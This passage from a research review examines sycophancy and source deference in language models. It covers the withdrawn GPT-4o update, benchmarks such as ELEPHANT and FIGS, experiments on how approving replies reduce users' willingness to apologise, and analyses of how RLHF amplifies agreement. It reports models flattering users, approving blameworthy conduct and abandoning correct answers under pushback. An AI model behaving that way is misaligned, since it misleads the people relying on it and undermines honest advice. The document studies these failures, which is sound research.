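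In a second experiment, one human and one LLM gave opposite answers. The models rarely changed the answers they had given alone. On reading comprehension, they changed 7.1% of their answers when the human was an expert and 4.1% when the human was a friend. When they changed an answer, they sided with the expert in 91% of cases but with the friend in only 40%.

Being human therefore doesn't explain the deference. The human experts had a credential that the LLMs lacked, so the experiment cannot show that models prefer human experts to equally qualified LLMs. Adding a condition with an LLM described as an expert in the subject would separate the effect of expertise from that of being human. The results fit Seo and colleagues' finding that an unnamed expert sways models much more than a user who claims to be one.

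### Labels that say nothing about competence

Some source labels change a model's judgment even though they give no information about expertise. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once without a source and nine times with different labels, such as "a person from France" or the name of an LLM, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

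When no source was given, average agreement was mostly above 90%. All four models agreed less when the label named a person from China. The drop was largest in the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, at 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's 4.5-point drop was not statistically significant.

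Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. This suggests that the model marked the statement down because it didn't fit the views expected of a Chinese author, not because it judged the author unreliable. The effect also depends on the topic, since Deepseek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza under the Chinese label.

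### Rank between agents

Developers of multi-agent systems often give the agents job titles, which can create a hierarchy. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) simulated conversations between agents in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to persuade the other, starting from arguments in an existing dataset, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

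| Model | Lower-ranking persuader succeeds | Higher-ranking persuader succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% |

Every model was more persuasive in the higher role, though the small gap for Llama 3.1 70B was not statistically significant. The gap for Qwen2.5 7B is 5.9 points in this table but 4.7 in another table in the paper, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts in about four out of five conversations.

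The higher-ranking agents may also have argued differently. The opening arguments were fixed, but the models wrote the rest of the conversation in their assigned roles. In separate conversations about shared tasks, first-person plural pronouns such as "we" made up 3.7% of the words from GPT-4.1's higher-ranking agents and 2.9% of those from its lower-ranking ones. Dolan (2026) quotes Vijjini in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* as saying that a chatbot told it is the boss "starts talking like a boss". Part of the gap could therefore come from a more persuasive style. Mammen and colleagues used one-line endorsements, which rule out that explanation for their results.

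The effect weakened slightly as conversations went on. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gap fell from 5.9 points at turn 5 to 5.1 at turn 15. When Vijjini and colleagues described the effect to GPT-5 and asked the model to avoid it, the gap almost disappeared, but the agents also became nearly impossible to persuade, with success rates below 2% for both ranks.

### When deference is right

None of these experiments on credentials and rank told the model how often its source is right, so a changed answer does not show whether the model deferred too much.

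A simple calculation gives a standard for comparison. Suppose that a model is 54.3% sure of its answer to a question with four options, which matches DeepSeek's accuracy on MedQA, and divides the remaining 45.7% equally among the other three. A physician who is right with probability r chooses one of those three. If the physician's errors are also spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule gives the two answers these relative weights:

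model's answer: 0.543 × (1 − r)/3

physician's answer: (0.457/3) × r

The physician's answer outweighs the model's own exactly when r, the physician's accuracy, is above 0.543, so in this case the model should follow whoever is more likely to be right. If the physician is right 80% of the time, the physician's answer has about a 68% probability of being correct.

DeepSeek's deference to physicians may be a sensible policy on average, even though its accuracy fell by 35.6 points when the physician endorsed a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed a right one, so a physician's endorsement would raise accuracy overall if physicians were right more than 35.6/(38.1 + 35.6) = 48% of the time. This assumes that physicians are equally likely to be right on every question. A first-year student's endorsement lowered accuracy whether it was right or wrong, so it would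 not have helped this model however reliable the student was.

The weight that a model gives a source can also be converted into an implied reliability. On reading comprehension, Bajaj and Tiganj measured how far nine people or LLMs moved Llama 3.3 70B towards a wrong answer. The shift in log-odds was 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for other LLMs and 2.31 for friends. If the nine had answered independently and each was right with probability r, the correct shift would be

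shift = 9 × ln[r/(1 − r)]

Solving for r gives 71% for each expert, 60% for each LLM and 56% for each friend. These levels of trust are moderate. But if the nine experts had copied one another, the model should have counted them as one opinion, and the same shift would imply trusting that opinion to be right more than 99.9% of the time. The model would have done better to check the passage in the prompt than to rely on any of the groups.

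A more direct test would state a track record, such as "right on 60 of the last 100 questions", and compare the model's shift with the shift Bayes' rule requires. Real users may also claim credentials they don't have. Suppose that half of the users who claim to be physicians are physicians who answer 80% of the questions correctly, and that the other half guess at random among four options. Users who make the claim are then right only 52.5% of the time, so a model that is 54.3% sure of its own answer should keep it.

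## Approving of the user's conduct and ideas, studied since 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Most tests of sycophancy at the time checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, so they could miss these forms of social sycophancy.

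### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the episode twice within days. In the first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in post-training, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The statement gives no separate measurements of each change's effect, so it is plausible but unproven that the thumbs ratings contributed.

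The update did well in automated tests before release, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive reactions from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers that users liked.

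OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try new versions early. In its first statement, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose between personalities. That choice gives users more control, but it doesn't help someone who prefers to hear that they are right.

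### Measuring approval without an answer key

There is no answer key for whether a user was wrong to leave rubbish in a park that had no bins. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by praising them or by not challenging them.

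The benchmark labels each reply as sycophantic (1) or not (0) on a given dimension and compares it with a human reply to the same request:

score = average of (label of the model's reply − label of the human reply)

The table shows the average score for 11 models. A score of 0 means that the model protects face as often as people do. The first dataset has 3,027 requests for personal advice, with human replies from forums and advice columns.

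| The reply ... | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| accepts the user's framing of the situation | 88% | 60% |

GPT-4o assigned the labels. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on at least 83% of a sample.

Approval is harder to justify in the second dataset, which contains 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the author was at fault. Readers had decided that the author was at fault in all of these posts, but the models still protected the author's face 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters did. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which validated authors about as often as people did and accepted their framing 21 percentage points less often.

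A model might also approve of these authors because its moral standards differ from Reddit's. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 1,591 conflicts in which readers had judged the author not at fault. GPT-4o retold each conflict from the other person's side, and the models judged each version separately, answering only "at fault" or "not at fault" in the forum's abbreviations. A model with a consistent view of who was wrong should not clear both people, but on average the models did so in 48% of conflicts.

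| Model | Clears both people | Validates both in a full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 57% |

The second column is weaker evidence of sycophancy, since both people in a quarrel can have good reason to be upset. The first column is also flawed, because a model that blamed neither person could only answer by clearing both.

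The researchers also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer asking about their own behaviour. GPT-4o still cleared both people in 35% of conflicts and Llama 3.3 70B in 68%, almost the same as before. The verdicts in the first column therefore seem to reflect a tendency to clear whichever person's side of the story the model reads, more than a tendency to please the user. Validation in full replies did depend on the user's role. After the change to third person, GPT-4o validated both people in 29% of conflicts, down from 69%, and Llama did so in 4%, down from 57%.

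Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, extended the test to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and found less moral sycophancy. Wang tested only one reasoning model, so the difference may have causes other than reasoning.

A model's resistance to factual pushback doesn't predict how it handles personal advice. Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tested factual pushback, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tested personal advice. Developers' announcements don't predict this behavior either. According to Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI claimed that it had minimized sycophancy when it released GPT-5. In their tests, GPT-5 was among the more direct models when giving advice, but it was the most likely to accept users' unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

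### What "49% more often" means

In March 2026, *Science* published a related study by some of the same researchers, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It reported that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Press reports differ on whether this means per cent or percentage points. The Decoder, for example, wrote "49 percent more often".

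A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues compares human and model replies to the 3,027 requests for advice used in ELEPHANT. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's action, humans approved in 39.1%. The models approved in 77.2 to 94.3%, with an average of 87.4%. That average is 48 percentage points above the human figure, or 123% higher in relative terms.

The 49 appears to be the average of the 48-point gap and two other figures, 51 and 47, neither of which can be a relative increase. The 51 comes from the Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. The models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases, and the human rate is 0% by definition. The 47 is the percentage of clear replies in which the models approved of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The researchers had no human replies to those statements.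 Only the 48-point gap compares models with advice that people wrote.

The size of this gap depends on which replies are counted. The rate leaves out replies that took no clear position, which made up 57 to 86% of each model's replies and 68.5% of the human ones. When all replies are included, the models explicitly approved in about 25% and humans in about 12%. The ratio is still about two to one, but the gap shrinks to 13 points. The difference in disapproval is larger, with humans explicitly disapproving in 19% of their replies and the models in about 3%.

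### Effects on the people who ask

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man had told his family about his wife's pregnancy at a gathering hosted by his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Readers had judged the four authors to be in the wrong, but the participants did not know this. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the author's conduct.

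In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. Participants in all three experiments gave ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

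| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising, improving the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The participants who imagined a conflict also wrote letters to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a disapproving reply and 50% after an approving one.

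Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In the first and third experiments, they said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. This preference gives developers a commercial reason to keep models agreeable, and it may explain why the A/B test of the GPT-4o update looked good.

The first experiment also varied the tone, and the second varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. Neither factor changed how much approval affected people's judgments, although participants trusted the supposed AI less. Labeling the adviser as an AI is therefore unlikely to protect users from this influence.

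The study tested only approval and disapproval, with no neutral condition, so it cannot show how much approval made participants less willing to apologise and how much disapproval made them more willing. Either effect could account for the whole difference. The researchers explain that participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

The experiment with real conflicts also had no independent judgment of who was at fault. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous situations, and each model's verdict was fixed before the conversation began. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts avoided this problem, but the participants had no relationship at stake. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised.

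The approving model resembles ordinary assistants. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without the special instructions, both approved of the users' actions at rates much closer to the approving model's than to the disapproving model's.

An exploratory analysis suggests how approval might reduce users' willingness to apologise. The approving model mentioned the other person less often and encouraged users to consider that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. Advice that acknowledges the user's feelings but also discusses the other person might therefore do less harm, though the study didn't test this.

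### Earlier conversations and stored profiles

Most tests start a new conversation for each question, but real assistants may have access to weeks of earlier messages or to a memory profile, a stored summary of what the user has told them. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students sent their everyday questions to GPT-4.1 Mini through a website that kept each student's questions in one conversation. Each student asked an average of 90 questions and produced about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, either alone or with one of three additions: a student's conversation, a memory profile of the student,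 or an artificial conversation unrelated to any student. They measured how often the advice failed to point out any wrongdoing by the user.

Memory profiles had the largest effect on three models, increasing agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, a student's conversation increased agreement by 25%, but a profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

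Part of the increase had nothing to do with the user. The artificial conversations made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable, so any earlier conversation in the prompt can be enough to make a model more agreeable. For Gemini, the profiles had a much larger effect, which suggests that information about the user matters too. Length cannot explain that effect, because a profile is far shorter than two weeks of messages.

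Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. Explanations moved towards a student's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred the views of 45% of students with at least some accuracy, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%.

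This second effect is harder to call a fault, because an explanation that starts from a reader's concerns may be easier to understand. The researchers also accept that the line between personalization and sycophancy depends on what one judges to be excessive. The case against the first effect is stronger, because a student's earlier questions about coursework are irrelevant to whether someone in an unrelated dispute behaved badly.

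### The wording of the request

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions. One version was neutral, and one told the model to judge independently. Each of the other six added a sentence in which the user sounded confident, sounded unsure, asked for reassurance, said that others agreed, expressed distress or raised the opposing view.

The models often became more approving when users asked for reassurance or expressed distress. They tended to be less approving when given the opposing view or told to judge independently. Responding more gently to a distressed user is sensible, but the user's distress does not change who was at fault.

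Their measure of sensitivity is the share of pairs of versions in which one reply is sycophantic and the other is not. Eight versions make 28 pairs. If m of the eight replies are sycophantic, then

sensitivity = m(8 − m)/28

A model that approves only when the user asks for reassurance scores 7/28, or 0.25. The maximum score, 0.57, occurs when half the replies are sycophantic. A model that approves every time scores 0, so a low score is a good sign only if the model also rarely approves of the neutral version. The score can exaggerate the problem because it rises when a model correctly follows the instruction to judge independently and because it counts changes due to chance.

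### Apps, programming interfaces and warmth

Researchers usually send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a model directly. Most people use an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions and sometimes memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which mainly used APIs.

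Researchers sent 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts from ELEPHANT to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, through both the API and the app. Each prompt to an app started a new conversation, so earlier messages could not explain the differences. The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, which would turn a rate of 30% through the API into 76% in the app. But DeepSeek's app cleared both people of blame in 43% of conflicts, compared with 82.3% for its API. API results can therefore overstate or understate the sycophancy that app users see. This also applies to most of the ELEPHANT results, which came from APIs.

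Kirgis and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o gave less overt praise in ChatGPT than through the API, and that GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Their comparison used long conversations and counted a different behaviour, so it does not contradict the newer study.

Klem and Peters suggest that instructions to sound warm and supportive may make apps more sycophantic. In 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* that training language models to respond more warmly made them less accurate. In the *Science* experiments, a warmer tone did not change how a reply affected people's judgments. The two results are compatible because the *Science* researchers changed only the style and kept the verdict the same, while training for warmth can also change what the model tells the user. Companies do not disclose everything their apps add to prompts, so warmth is only one possible explanation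 for the difference between apps and APIs.

### Current models

Several models in these studies are no longer current. In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer ones on FIGS, a benchmark of simulated conversations. Its 390 sycophancy scenarios cover everyday matters such as family quarrels, health and work. In one, a user anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data.

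FIGS has no answer key either. A judge model finds the sentence that most strongly supports what the user wants and assesses how the reply would change without it. The failure is mild if the recommendation would stay the same, more serious if the main message would change, and most serious if the unsupported claim is the point of the reply or returns after the user pushes back.

Without special instructions, the models failed in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 42.3% and GLM 5.3 in 55.1%. About two thirds of the failures were mild. The most common failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence, and 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. Models failed most often in conversations about family and friends and least often in those about science and technology, so testing them only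 on facts would miss much of the problem.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's failures guided the choice of scenarios, so its figure is probably too high relative to the others. Even so, the rates show that sycophancy remains common in current models when users press for approval.

### When support is what the user needs

Someone who describes a painful experience may reasonably want sympathy before or instead of advice. ELEPHANT counts emotional validation as a form of sycophancy, though Cheng and colleagues accept that it can be appropriate. In one of their examples of validation, a mother who wants more confidence in making friends is told that her feelings are normal, which is kind and probably true.

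Pulipaka and colleagues argue that penalizing such replies could push developers towards cold assistants. FIGS therefore includes 110 added scenarios that test whether a model acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user. When the researchers instructed the models to prioritize accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failure rate on the added scenarios rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its failure rate on the added scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Without special instructions, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model, but it failed 26.4% of the added scenarios.

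However, a model can be both supportive and honest. The researchers wrote another prompt that asked for both, and all four models they tested it on became less sycophantic without becoming colder. Because the researchers tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, it may work less well elsewhere.

The objection is weaker against the *Science* study, which counted approval of users' actions rather than sympathy for their feelings. A model can tell the man who announced the pregnancy that his excitement is understandable but that he should apologise to his sister-in-law.

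Reddit verdicts are also an imperfect human standard. Readers hear only one side of a conflict, and the most popular comment may be popular because it is blunt or funny. The verdicts reflect the norms of a mostly Western, English-speaking forum. Cheng and colleagues reached similar conclusions using the judgments of paid online participants instead, which makes it less likely that the results depend on Reddit alone but does not remove the cultural limit.

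Matching human replies may not be the right goal. The friends and relatives people usually ask for advice often know the other person in a quarrel and have to live with the consequences of what they recommend. A model has heard only the user's account, so it has reason to ask what the other person would say before it approves or disapproves.

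## Where the biases come from

Researchers can trace position bias partly to causal masks and positional encodings, and wordy answers partly to reward models that overvalue length. They disagree more about the origin of sycophancy and of deference to sources in general. Some argue that models learn to agree because people reward agreement. Others find that base models already defer to claims in the prompt. A third group sees sycophancy as the useful ability to learn from the prompt, but with too much weight given to users' claims.

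### What people reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of the choices correctly on new pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

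Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the regression does not show which they favor when agreement and truthfulness conflict.

To test that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model from Claude 2's training to compare correct answers with persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because it scores detail more highly and the bare corrections had none. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately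 hard, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards the user's preferences, and it repeated more of the user's mistakes. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes and followed fewer suggestions. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

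### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward increases agreement. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user. Training raises the reward but penalizes moving far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer y becomes

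new probability(y) ∝ old probability(y) · e^(βr(y))

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization. Adding up the agreeing answers and the correcting answers separately gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing · m₁/m₀

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The paper states this result as a covariance, which is equivalent.

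For example, suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) and every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than every correcting one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e, or 2.72, and agreement rises to 40%. With β = 2, it rises to 65%. If the starting model agrees 1% of the time, β = 1 raises this to 2.7%. The same reward therefore changes the agreement rate more when the starting model gives both kinds of answer fairly often than when it almost always gives one kind.

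Under weak optimization, only the difference in average reward matters, but strong optimization can reverse the result. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 4. The agreeing answers average 0.4, so weak optimization reduces agreement. But at β = 1, the rare high scores raise m₁ to 6.4, compared with 2.7 for m₀, and the odds of agreeing more than double.

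The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from raters' choices between them. If the reward model reproduces those choices perfectly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring them are positive. Raters preferring the agreeing answer in most pairs isn't enough. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.1 and correcting answers get the higher average reward.

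Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

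The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change well, but the same measurements limit how much it explains, because the reward favoured correction on most prompts. A higher reward for agreement also does not prove that human raters caused it, since a reward model may fail to identify the right answer.

The paper also conjectures that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since someone with a misconception may prefer an answer that repeats it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from users rating answers to their own prompts, though the effect of those ratings alone is unknown.

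### Preference data, judge instructions and user profiles

Agreement is a fault only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a grader model to assess how valid each claim was and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

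| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which is evidence against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest figure in the table is for invalid claims.

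If most claims in the data are valid, even a preference for appropriate agreement could teach a reward model to favor agreement in general, including with invalid claims. Optimization could then amplify this bias. The researchers raise the possibility that a reward model may overgeneralize in this way, but they did not train models on the three datasets to test it.

They tested training with an LLM judge in place of human raters. Claude Opus wrote scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, from a prompt that never mentioned sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded agreement. Those for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

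After 1,000 training steps on such instructions, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for instructions that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% for neutral ones. The effect is small, even though the researchers picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random produced changes in both directions.

The largest effect in the study came from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, which required no training. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models responded to the match between the profile and the question. The profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding separated it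 from the question.

This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that memory profiles make several models more agreeable. A profile can trigger agreement, but that does not explain why a model responds to it.

### Gap and push

If approval is the main cause, sycophancy should be rare before post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 saved versions of open models from five lineages, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each lineage starts with a base model. The most complete lineages also include versions saved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then after preference training, and then after any final steps before release.

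The researchers showed each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability it gave to each letter. They calculated two quantities:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push from the suggestion is at least as large as the original gap, in log-odds, between the model's own answer and the suggested one. For example, a model with a gap of 3 prefers its own answer by about 20 to 1. A push of 2 reduces the gap to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. A second model has a gap of 1, and a push of 1.5 takes it to −0.5, so it now prefers the suggested answer by about 1.6 to 1 and switches. Counting switches would make the second model look more sycophantic, although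 the suggestion influenced the first model more.

Post-training made the typical gap between a model's first and second choices 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. Because of this larger gap, post-trained models flipped their answers less often than their base models after a single suggestion, even though the suggestion pushed them no less. The larger gap also made their wrong answers harder to correct.

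Model size did not have this effect. Among Llama 3.1 models, the 70-billion-parameter base model had a smaller lead than the 8-billion-parameter post-trained model.

### Ranking sources before post-training

Yao and colleagues also varied who made the suggestion and how. They compared ten pairs of wordings, such as a statement by a professor and one by a stranger who is almost always wrong. Testing each pair on five model lineages and four datasets gave 200 comparisons. In 196 of them, the same wording had more influence on both the base model and its released descendant. Models therefore seem to acquire much of their ranking of sources in pretraining, the initial training on text, and keep it afterwards.

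Much of the effect came from merely naming an option, so this ranking does not mean that base models are good at judging credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about as much influence as this bare mention, and the professor had only about one unit of log-odds more. Models began to discount the stranger after post-training, though only slightly in the main set. A user who insisted on an answer also moved the models more than a professor did.

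In the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages, post-training raised the influence of the professor and the user to between two and four units above that of the bare mention. The Llama lineage stayed close to its base model. Pretraining can therefore set the order of the sources' influence, while post-training determines how much they matter.

### Objections after an answer

Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the user objected after the model had answered. The user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The researchers divided each model's correct answers into fifths by gap, to compare models at the same level of confidence.

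The three base models that could be measured mostly kept their answers. When answers were grouped into fifths by certainty, these models gave up at most 20% of each fifth, except for Qwen2.5's two least certain fifths, and almost none of their most certain answers. Post-trained models gave up more of their answers than their base models did at comparable levels of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. OLMo 2 has no baseline because its base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

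Preference training cannot be the only source of this capitulation, because models already capitulated after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage, capitulation was highest at that stage and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it rose at every stage. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may contain apologies and retractions, but the study did not examine which part of the training data was responsible.

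Keeping an answer is also not clear evidence of good judgment in a base model, because a model trained only to continue text may copy the letter it has just written. Llama's base model gave up about half of its answers, at every level of certainty, when the user's reply named an alternative, so its apparent resistance depended on the reply's wording.

Other studies place the change at different stages of training. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026), in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a challenge that gave no argument, and by Blank and colleagues (2026), in which capitulation grew mainly during preference training. The studies use different methods to test base models in conversation, and the models' training recipes may also differ.

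### Opposite results for the same base models

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the pretraining account. They tested seven cues, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, wrongly labelled examples and an invented earlier answer from the assistant. Four of the five base models hardly ever flipped to the cued answer. The table gives the number of flips among cases in which the model was right without the cue and, with it, either kept its answer or switched to the cued one. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

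| Family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
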